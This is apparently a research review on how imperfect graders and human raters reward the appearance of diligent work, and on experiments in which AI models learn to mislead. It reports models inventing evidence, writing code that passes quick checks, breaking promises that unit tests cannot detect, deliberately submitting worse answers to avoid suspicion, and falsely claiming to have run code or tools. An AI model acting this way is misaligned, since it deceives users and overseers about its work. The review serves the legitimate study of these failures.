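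Access to sources doesn't explain the gap, since people in both studies could open the cited pages, but they may not have done so. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents reported checking chatbots' answers some of the time, but only 14 people always did, and 39 never did. People check more when checking is the task. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), 64% of participants opened both documents supplied for every claim they assessed. Someone voting on a website has asked a question for their own purposes and may just want the answer.

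Expertise alone doesn't explain the rest, because the experts also differ from one another. Length had no clear effect on the SciArena researchers' preferences, but longer answers gained 21.4 points with the ResearchQA annotators. No study has given experts and general users the same answers, with and without sources, so we don't yet know how much expertise and sources each contribute.

Hou and colleagues suggest giving AI judges tools to look up the cited documents. That would probably help, but a judge with tools can still defer to what someone else tells it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but failed the run because a false note from a supposed expert had marked it as faulty. Without the note, a judge with the same evidence passed the run.

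### Teaching a model where to cite

Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, studied which statements people want a source for. Their 402 participants compared 2,596 pairs of Wikipedia sentences and chose the sentence in each pair that needed a citation more. They chose medical claims over vague ones 76% of the time. They also chose sentences containing numbers more often than any of the 11 models tested did, although GPT-5 and Claude came close.

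They then trained five models on about half of these choices using direct preference optimization. Agreement with people rose by 5.76% on average. The smallest model, which had started at chance, improved by 11.8%, while two of the five got slightly worse. Only one person judged each pair, so the training data were noisy.

This shows that preference training can change where a model puts its citations, but it doesn't show whether the model read the sources it cites. People want a source for text like Answer B, which contains two percentages, so a model trained this way would become more likely to attach one whether or not it had opened the page.

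### Length, lists and jargon

An answer can also look diligent because it is long, neatly organised or full of technical terms. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such features affect the choices of reward models and AI judges. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

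The reward models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Both groups strongly preferred lists, so that preference does seem to come from raters. Across all five features, which also included vagueness and flattery, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

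Bharadwaj and colleagues trace these preferences to small imbalances in the training data that the reward models then magnify. This explanation fits the preference for lists well, since in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer contained one. It doesn't explain the preference for length, because people had chosen the longer answer in 44.6% of the sampled pairs and the shorter one in 51.6%, yet the reward models still favoured longer answers. That preference may come from earlier training, or the models may be responding to something else that tends to accompany length.

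The researchers partly corrected these biases by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had been padded, filled with jargon or made vaguer. The preference for wordy answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, with little loss of overall accuracy. The same method would work badly for claims of checking. A reward model that sees only the final text would learn to give lower scores to the sentence "I checked three sources" even when it is true, and the policy would then score highest by not mentioning real checks.

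### "I tested this" and visible reasoning

The most direct experiment would be to show raters two copies of an answer, one with the added sentence "I tested this", and record which they prefer. No published study seems to have done this, or to have added a visible summary of the model's reasoning and measured the effect on preference votes. The existing evidence comes from AI judges and from people asked whether an answer is correct.

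Among studies of AI judges, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how judges respond to claims about work they can't observe. It added the comment "correct code" to the top of right and wrong solutions to programming problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 19% of the wrong Python programs without the comment and 35% with it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 49%. A comment implying that an expert had written the code had much less effect. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict didn't remove the effect. These models are now old, and the comment asserts that the code works without claiming that anyone tested it.

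Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) provide the closest evidence about people in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems, each with an answer from DeepSeek's R1, and paid them for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, or an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards.

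| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than those who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones, so they judged better. This result does not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. The result for the argument written afterwards fits that conclusion better, since the argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Each group had 25 people, so the smaller differences, including the summary's effect, could easily be chance.

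Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the real chain of thought helpful 56.5% of the time and the argument written afterwards helpful 83.0% of the time, though the model that wrote the argument had played no part in reaching the answer. If raters' approval of such explanations became a reward, it would favour satisfying explanations over accurate ones. Careful reading would only partly prevent this. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people shown flawed reasoning often missed the errors, and their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion.

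Raters may even respond to signs of work outside the text. On compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots, the software sometimes chose at random whether to generate a new answer, which unfolded on the screen, or show a stored one instantly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that had appeared both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared instantly. Voters also called the instant version less complete and more often incorrect. They may have taken the unfolding text as a sign of effort or found it easier to read, but Chen and colleagues can't tell which.

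A delay before an answer begins can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people found answers that began after two seconds less thoughtful and less useful than answers that began after nine or twenty. Participants often took the delay for deliberation. A reward model receives only the text, but if slower models also write in a recognisable style, it can learn to reward that style when voters were responding to the delay.

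### From votes to training

A regression on votes can indicate what a reward model might learn, even if it doesn't establish what caused the votes. Suppose Search Arena's users never looked at the citations and liked thorough answers, which happen to contain more of them. A reward model fitted to their votes could still learn to reward citations. The policy would then learn to add links, because that is easier than being thorough. If the coefficients of 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones carried over into the reward unchanged, an irrelevant link would add 93% as much to the reward as a supporting one, so the policy would gain little by finding a page that supports the claim.

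Findings about human raters may well not carry over unchanged to reward models. On the rewritten pairs, the scores of the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.67 with length, compared with −0.09 for people's judgments.

Regressions also describe the answers that existing models write, which in Search Arena contained about six citations on average. They can't show what happens once a policy learns that links raise its reward and puts forty in an answer. The SciArena researchers' dislike of repetition suggests that raters might tire of so many. If the policy kept adding sources to reassure doubtful raters and made the answer worse, that would be overjustification.

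The largest gap is that none of these analyses compares votes with what the model did. If a model cited the right pages from memory, they would still be labeled as supporting citations in Search Arena, and only the trace would show that the model never opened them. Miroyan and colleagues published the retrieved URLs and reasoning traces along with the votes, so someone could count how often models claimed work they hadn't done and add that count to the same regression.

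Even that would only measure what raters reward. To find out what a policy learns from such feedback, researchers have to train a model on it and observe the model's behavior.

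## Training experiments with graders who cannot check everything

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first detailed experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model. The researchers trained models by ordinary methods, then paid people to judge answers from before and after training. Unlike many earlier studies of misleading models, this one used no prompts, data or rewards that encouraged deception.

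### A long passage and three minutes to judge it

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most adults would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for an algorithm problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases.

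Both tasks had an answer key. Three to five people without a time limit had decided the answer to each reading question, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They earned more for correct verdicts.

The experiments used small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. One reading model trained against a reward model that imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments on the same task. Another trained against a general reward model, which the researchers fitted to 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots. Wen and colleagues list the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument.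 If that list is complete, this reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. They observed that people tested programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator's verdicts and another's. The correlation between true correctness and the evaluators' verdicts was only 0.49.

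### More approval for the same number of right answers

Training barely changed how often the models were right. It changed how often people believed them.

| Reward in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
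| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain why the trained model's wrong answers won approval. By Lang and colleagues' definition, this is deceptive inflation relative to the model before training.

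The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes either way, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of readers under the two reward models and for 90% of programmers, so the result did not come from a few people who were easily fooled. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049), because only ten people took part.

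### Using the answer key as the reward

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with the answer key as the reward. The reading model earned a reward only for the right answer, and the programming model only for a program that passed every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness improved this time, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. Approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. Flaws in the reward therefore seem to be the main reason the models' mistakes became more convincing, and reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably have that effect.

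In programming, this control comes close to varying how much of the work a grader checks. The model and the problems stayed the same, but one grader ran two tests and the other ran about 34. Training with two tests taught the model to write programs that pass a quick check, while training with all of them made it better at programming and brought the evaluators' confidence closer to its actual performance. But both graders checked only how the finished program behaved, so the comparison can't show what a grader gains from seeing how a model worked.

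The reward in the reading control did not depend on the argument, so training gave the model no incentive to write a good one. Evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and often chose "not sure". A developer who stops rewarding explanations removes the incentive to make them misleading, but may end up with a model that explains itself badly.

### What the models learned to write

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. At first the evidence was often nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed, but after training it was convincing. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with quotations full of statistics, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, switching less often from defending one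 option to defending the other, and their fallacies were harder to spot.

The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never trained on those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%. The evaluator's first test exposed an error in the original model's program, but the evaluator missed the errors in the trained model's program. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading the code and relied on tests, their weakest way of checking it. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

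Neither model had tools, so the experiment doesn't measure fabricated actions such as claiming to have run code. An invented quotation comes closest, because it implies that the model found those words in a source, but evaluators with more time could have checked the quotation against the passage.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it separated bad behavior from good almost perfectly.

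These models are tiny and old by current standards. The effect on the same tasks would probably be smaller today, because a current model could solve many of the problems and would have less to gain from persuasive wrong answers. But on tasks at the edge of a current model's ability, evaluators are also more likely to be unable to judge the answers reliably.

### Searches that the reward ignores

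Experiments with search agents come closer to the case where raters cannot observe the work. They use outcome feedback, in which a program compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for training search agents. The first gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. The second, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the third adds a reward for correct format to F1. Agents trained with either F1 reward made fewer and fewer tool calls as their reward climbed, while those trained with exact match kept making many. All three rewards raised accuracy on new questions well above the untrained model's 9.2%, and the best run, with plain F1, reached 35.2%. The agents may therefore have dropped searches that weren't helping. There were only three runs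 per reward, and they were noisy. Still, the amount of searching depended on a scoring formula that does not measure searching, so rewarding good answers may not preserve the research behind them.

In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) asked which parts of a search agent such training improves. The method splits the agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. It then builds all sixteen combinations of trained and untrained roles and measures each role's average contribution. Training raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but better queries accounted for at most 15% of the gain. In larger models, and those that already formatted their answers well, more of the gain came from extracting the answer and less from reasoning.

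The untrained models may already have written decent queries, or a reward at the end of the process may most easily improve the last step. The agents came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, which are well behind current models, so the exact shares probably don't hold for newer ones. But an agent's final score can improve a lot while its searching improves very little.

### Does the model know it has a grader?

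None of the models so far needed any notion of a grader, because training could have reinforced their convincing arguments in the same way that it reinforced the robot hand's misleading position. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls unintended behavior that earns high reward "reward-hacking" and separates it from "reward-seeking", in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts on it. A video game boat that spins in circles to collect reward is reward-hacking, but it does no such reasoning. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example by deciding not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice.

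The distinction matters for hidden work because a habit of inventing quotations may stay confined to reading tasks, whereas a model that predicts what the grader can see could skip the unseen part of any task, including tasks it was not trained on.

A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score both do good work when the grader rewards good work, so behavior alone rarely shows which is which. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believe about their graders. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to raise capabilities and included no safety training.

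They trained each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and style guides. In one set, the documents claimed that OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model received the opposite claims. If *G* is the grader, *D* the other party and *f* the coding style, the measure is

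$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style *f* after learning that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that changes would still show up in styles the model nearly always uses.

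The conflict between the two parties is essential. In early attempts, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models generalized those wishes to everyone else. For example, the researchers trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required list comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership would endorse the law and started writing list comprehensions.

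Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or the law more than earlier versions did. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and mixed on longer agentic ones. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little during training. The method also identified models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on unit tests. The average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its cheating version. It was 2 points for Kimi K2.5 and 15 for its cheating version.

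### A promise that the unit tests cannot see

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers ran a similar experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. When the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When they claimed that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The corresponding rates for the early version were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

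The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises, but they could stop it from doing so. After reading that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promises more often than the early version did. This is good news for a developer if its grader can tell whether a model is honest, and bad news otherwise.

In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version notes that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure even if the task gets done. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which an unfinished task would fail, so it makes the promise and breaks it. Unit tests check the finished code and can't detect the broken promise, much as a rater who reads a final text can't see the search behind it.

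This also changes what an audit can achieve. The earlier calculation assumed that a developer compares some share *q* of answers with their traces, and that training depends on the average result. But a reward-seeking model responds to its estimate of whether anyone will check this particular answer. Random audits still work if the model can't predict them. If it learns that nobody opens logs of thousands of lines, or that graders check code but never reading, then *q* is effectively zero in those cases, whatever the average. This is an inference from the result of Højmark and colleagues, who didn't vary how much the grader could see. They do mention a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

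The evidence for this result comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 had none of the safety training that a released model gets. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is some evidence against the effect being general, but it isn't decisive, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work and warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the method failed. Newer models do show some awareness of graders. According to an account of Anthropic's tests that Højmark and colleagues cite, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never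 mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Awareness of a grader is weaker than siding with it, a distinction that Højmark and colleagues also make in the blog version of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

### Why such traits spread

A reward can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, selection changes the average level of a trait in proportion to the covariance between the trait and success. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as the sentence "I checked three sources", that covariance is

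$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})$$

where *p* is the share of answers with the trait and the two averages are the rewards of answers with and without it. The grader needn't care about the sentence at all. If thorough answers score well and tend to contain it, the sentence spreads along with them. The formula also shows why a starting point matters. For the same difference in reward, a trait in half of all answers spreads about 25 times as fast as a trait in one answer out of a hundred, and a trait that never occurs can't spread at all. The reading model that Wen and colleagues trained was already inventing evidence before reinforcement learning began, so training had plenty to select from. The formula leaves out how a change in one kind of answer alters others, which in a neural network can be large.

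Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Diverse training can favor reward-seeking over environment-specific skills. Suppose training has 10,000 steps, split evenly across environments. With 10 environments, a skill that helps in only one of them gets 1,000 steps of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10. Thinking about what the grader wants can help in all 10,000 steps either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse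 enough. Real skills overlap between environments much more than this, which weakens the effect.

If the prediction holds, it is a problem for developers, because adding variety to training is a standard way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks. Every grader that reads only final texts would give a model some reward for describing checks it never made, while knowing which database holds rent statistics helps with very few questions. Good habits can also spread. When OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader program, the resulting model became more truthful and transparent and improved on dozens of other evaluations, including some for deception and reward hacking.

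### Changing only what the grader sees

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing a grader the trace. Wen and colleagues changed how accurate the reward was, and Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about it. A more direct test would train two copies of one model with search and code tools on the same open-ended questions, using the same AI judge. The judge would read only the final text from one copy, but both the final text and the trace from the other. Researchers would then compare each copy's statements about its work with what it did.

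It would be worth training a third copy whose judge gets a trace of similar length from an unrelated run, since a judge may score an answer differently merely because a trace comes with it. If the copy with the real trace made fewer false claims than both of the others, the information in the trace would probably be the reason.

To find out whether a model uses the pages it opens, researchers have to interfere with its work, for instance by returning an empty page and checking whether the answer changes. Counting tool calls wouldn't be enough, because a model can open pages without using them.

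## Tests that remove tools, files or usable results

One simple way to check whether a model describes its work truthfully is to remove something the task requires. For example, if a model has no code tool, any claim that it ran code is false, and nobody has to read a long trace to know this. Researchers have withheld tools, left out images and made tools return useless data, then checked whether the model admitted that it couldn't do the work.

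### A laptop that o3 did not have

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no code tool. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model*. In one conversation, a user asked for a random 512-bit prime number (about 155 digits). o3 supplied a number and claimed to have generated and tested it with a program, but the number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 replied that it had miscopied the number from a terminal window. The user then asked for the real prime, and o3 replied that it had closed the program and lost the number.

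A user who accepts such an excuse about a small copying error has no reason to doubt the larger false claim that the program ran.

Transluce measured the behaviour with investigator agents, language models that play the user and probe another model. The agents held 400 conversations with each of five models in one setting. In another, they held 500 with each model except o3, which got 2,000. The reasoning models (o3, o1 and o3-mini) falsely claimed to have run code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. The researchers also counted 71 cases in which o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat, which it once described as a 2021 MacBook Pro.

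The agents were looking for false claims and could keep pressing for them, so these results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter such claims. The comparison between models is more informative because all five faced the same kind of questioning.

### What Transluce thought might cause it

Preference training by raters who can't verify a model's past actions may be one cause. But it doesn't explain why the reasoning models were worse, because OpenAI also used preference training on its GPT models.

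Outcome feedback might explain the difference. OpenAI trained its reasoning models extensively with reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with checkable answers. If only the answer is checked, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful calculation, and admitting ignorance gets none. Imagining a program's output may also help a model reach the right answer. If so, training would strengthen the habit, and the grader would never penalise the model for giving a false account of how it got the answer.

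Transluce also pointed to discarded reasoning. OpenAI's software removes the model's chain of thought before the user's next message, so a model that has to explain an earlier answer sees only the final text of that answer. It could reply that it no longer has access to its reasoning, but training may never have rewarded that reply. This could account for many of the excuses, but not for false claims in a first answer, which the model writes with its reasoning still available.

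The last possible cause is the missing tool. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the model uses tools, including Python, within its chain of thought. When a tester removes Python, a model that normally has it may keep writing as though it were still available. But OpenAI released o1 and o3-mini without a built-in code tool, while GPT-4o had long used one in ChatGPT. If losing a familiar tool were the main cause, GPT-4o should have done worse than those two.

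### Factoring a number by hand

Halstead and Westover found a similar problem in a long task that required no tools. They gave o3-mini a short Python program, told it to carry out every step exactly as written, and asked it to report afterwards whether it had skipped any. The program factors 6,340,427 by trying each divisor in turn, starting from 2. A complete run would try 1,859 numbers that fail before reaching 1,861, and would return 1,861 and 3,407. o3-mini almost always concluded that the number was prime, and it often reported that it had skipped nothing.

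The researchers picked one conversation because it was so blatant. In it, the summary of o3-mini's reasoning shows the model settling on an answer after some rough checks, noticing that it had skipped steps, and deciding to tell the user that it hadn't. Discarded reasoning can't explain this false claim, because the model had only just produced the reasoning it contradicted.

Halstead and Westover suspect the cause is deliberative alignment, a training method OpenAI used to teach these models its written policies. In its reinforcement learning stage, a reward model scores how well an answer follows a policy, but it isn't given the chain of thought. If a user asks for a particular method and the model uses another, the model will usually score best by claiming it used the requested one.

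They tested this by comparing o1 with o1-preview, which by their account OpenAI had trained without that stage. Each model answered each of five versions of the factoring prompt about 30 times. The percentages in their text don't match their table. According to the counts in the table, o1-preview falsely claimed 61 times to have followed the procedure and admitted 60 times that it hadn't, while o1 made 123 false claims and only 3 admissions. The remaining attempts contained neither or hit a usage limit.

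This fits their explanation, but the two models may also differ in how much other training they had. The evidence is weaker for another part of the explanation, Halstead and Westover's suggestion that the model lies more readily when it is confident that the full procedure would give the same answer. With o3-mini, a comment in the code implying that the number was prime made false assurances more common. But two of the five later prompts differ only in that comment, and they show no such effect. o1-preview made 12 false claims with the comment and 15 without it, and o1 made 26 with it and 30 without it.

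The instruction to try thousands of divisors by hand is also odd, and Halstead and Westover concede that a model might take it as an invitation to pretend.

### Training a model to reason before it acts

Comparisons between finished commercial models leave too many differences uncontrolled. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured how its behavior changed. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then gave the model no tools. An AI judge counted how often the model invented the tool and its output.

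The model did this 34.8% of the time before the extra training, 41.4% after reinforcement learning on tool use without written reasoning, and 90.2% after the same training with a required reasoning step. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the factor most closely linked to the increase. That may be right, but the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so it may simply have learned more thoroughly that a request requires a tool.

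They also found that reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, with no tools involved, raised the rate of invented tools. The same explanation fits this result less well, because mathematics training doesn't reward a model for claiming to have looked up the time in a village. It may strengthen a broader habit of pressing on to an answer, which then appears when a tool is missing.

Newer models in the same family invented tools much less often. Qwen3-8B did so in 4.1% of cases with its thinking mode off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four requests. So a model can reason without inventing tools in anywhere near 90% of cases.

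Developers now run tests like this themselves. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with two sets of 500 prompts, covering unavailable tools and missing inputs. Anthropic reports honesty scores of 84.8% for Mythos and 89.5% for the later Claude Opus 4.7 on requests for unavailable tools. OpenAI has run comparable tests on GPT-5 with broken tools and missing images.

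### When a tool fails without an error message

In ordinary use, a model more often has a tool that fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 1,024 items, each asking for a fact that only a company's internal system could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The software forces the model to call the right tool, then returns an unusable result however often the model retries.

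An answer counts as dishonest if it gives a value without warning that it may be unreliable, or if it declines for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy that doesn't exist. The main results cover the 688 items where the tool is described as providing the requested information. All these results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to base its answer on what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
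|---|---|
| An error status (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| Data without the requested field | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A garbled value | 23.3% |
| The word "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

In every row but the first, the tool reported success. The overall rate was 14.1%. The model passed on failures that the software reported, but it often missed those it had to detect itself, especially when something else appeared in place of the value.

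The 45.3% includes replies that repeat the useless value, which Sethi and colleagues count as fabrication. A reply that gives an account balance as "[REDACTED]" is a poor answer but would hardly mislead anyone, unlike an invented sum such as $4,182.30. The published rates don't separate the two. The model did call the tool and misreported only the result, so these are not fabricated actions in the strict sense.

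When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line before its answer declaring whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, the dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Asking the model to verify the tool's output without giving it a way to declare failure helped less, with rates of 4.5% and 6.5% in two versions. However, every item in the benchmark was a failed retrieval, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly. The tests don't measure whether the extra line also makes a model reject good data.

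### Pressure from the user

The zero for declared errors doesn't hold when the user pushes for an answer. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 requests each, along with a visible record of a failed tool call. With no special instructions, 22.8% of the answers claimed a success that the record didn't support. The rate was 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra, both much more recent than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, had the lowest rate, 6.0%.

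Nearly all of the false success came from two kinds of prompt. In the first three models tested, prompts that forced a choice of answer led to false success 85.0% of the time. Prompts that encouraged the model to conceal the failure also produced many false claims, and the average across all prompts implies a rate of up to about 58% for this kind. Neutral prompts, urgent ones and ones that hinted at an expected answer gave rates near zero, which agrees with Sethi and colleagues' findings. The different kinds of prompt used different tasks, so the wording may not be the only cause of this large gap.

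An instruction to be open about failures reduced the rate of false success to 9.3%. A fixed form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%. Models were much more honest when the required format had a place to report failure, as Sethi and colleagues also found. A model that stops making false claims so easily probably had no firm plan to deceive, though it may still have learned that a smooth answer is the safer default.

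### When the software never runs the action

Some fabrication begins in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied 13 models working with simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. The share of runs in which a model reported a tool result when no tool had run ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These estimates are low because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge found.

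The harness prompted models to write a line naming an action, such as a weather lookup, and was then supposed to run the action and show the model the result. But it didn't stop the model after the action line, so a model could go on to write its final answer in the same response. The harness then used the final answer and ended the episode without running the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call.

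The model had therefore written a tool call that a different harness would have run. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-calling format. The harness doesn't fully explain the failure, though, because the model wrote a temperature before looking one up, and GPT-4o called a tool every time in the same harness.

In Gurram's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of the ordinary tasks whose answers Gurram could verify. A simple scoring rule that looked for words from a reference text accepted 63.4% of its answers, while a program that compared each answer with the trace and the correct tool results accepted 5.6%. A developer who trained on the simple score would reward this model for making results up. People who judged the answers against a short description of each task did only somewhat better than the simple rule. In a sample of 85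 runs, a majority of three annotators accepted eight answers that described plausible results although no tool had run.

### Which explanation fits which evidence

The harness explanation is the easiest to test, because the log records whether the model requested an action that never ran. It fits most of Gurram's cases, but not the o3 laptop case or the o3-mini factoring case, where the model had no tool to call. To check for a harness fault, researchers can run the same tasks with the model's built-in calling format and count the false reports that remain.

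Role-play is a more plausible explanation when the prompt takes something for granted. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, including details such as licence plates and tumours. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it answered less accurately than when it had pretended to see one. The wording of the request evidently changed how the model worked, as well as how it described its work.

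Transluce's agents and Halstead and Westover's odd instructions may have had a similar effect. But a model that is only playing along should stop when asked seriously whether any of it is real, and o3 responded to such challenges by inventing more. A cleaner test would tell the model before the task that it has no code tool. Any false claims it still made would need an explanation other than playing along.

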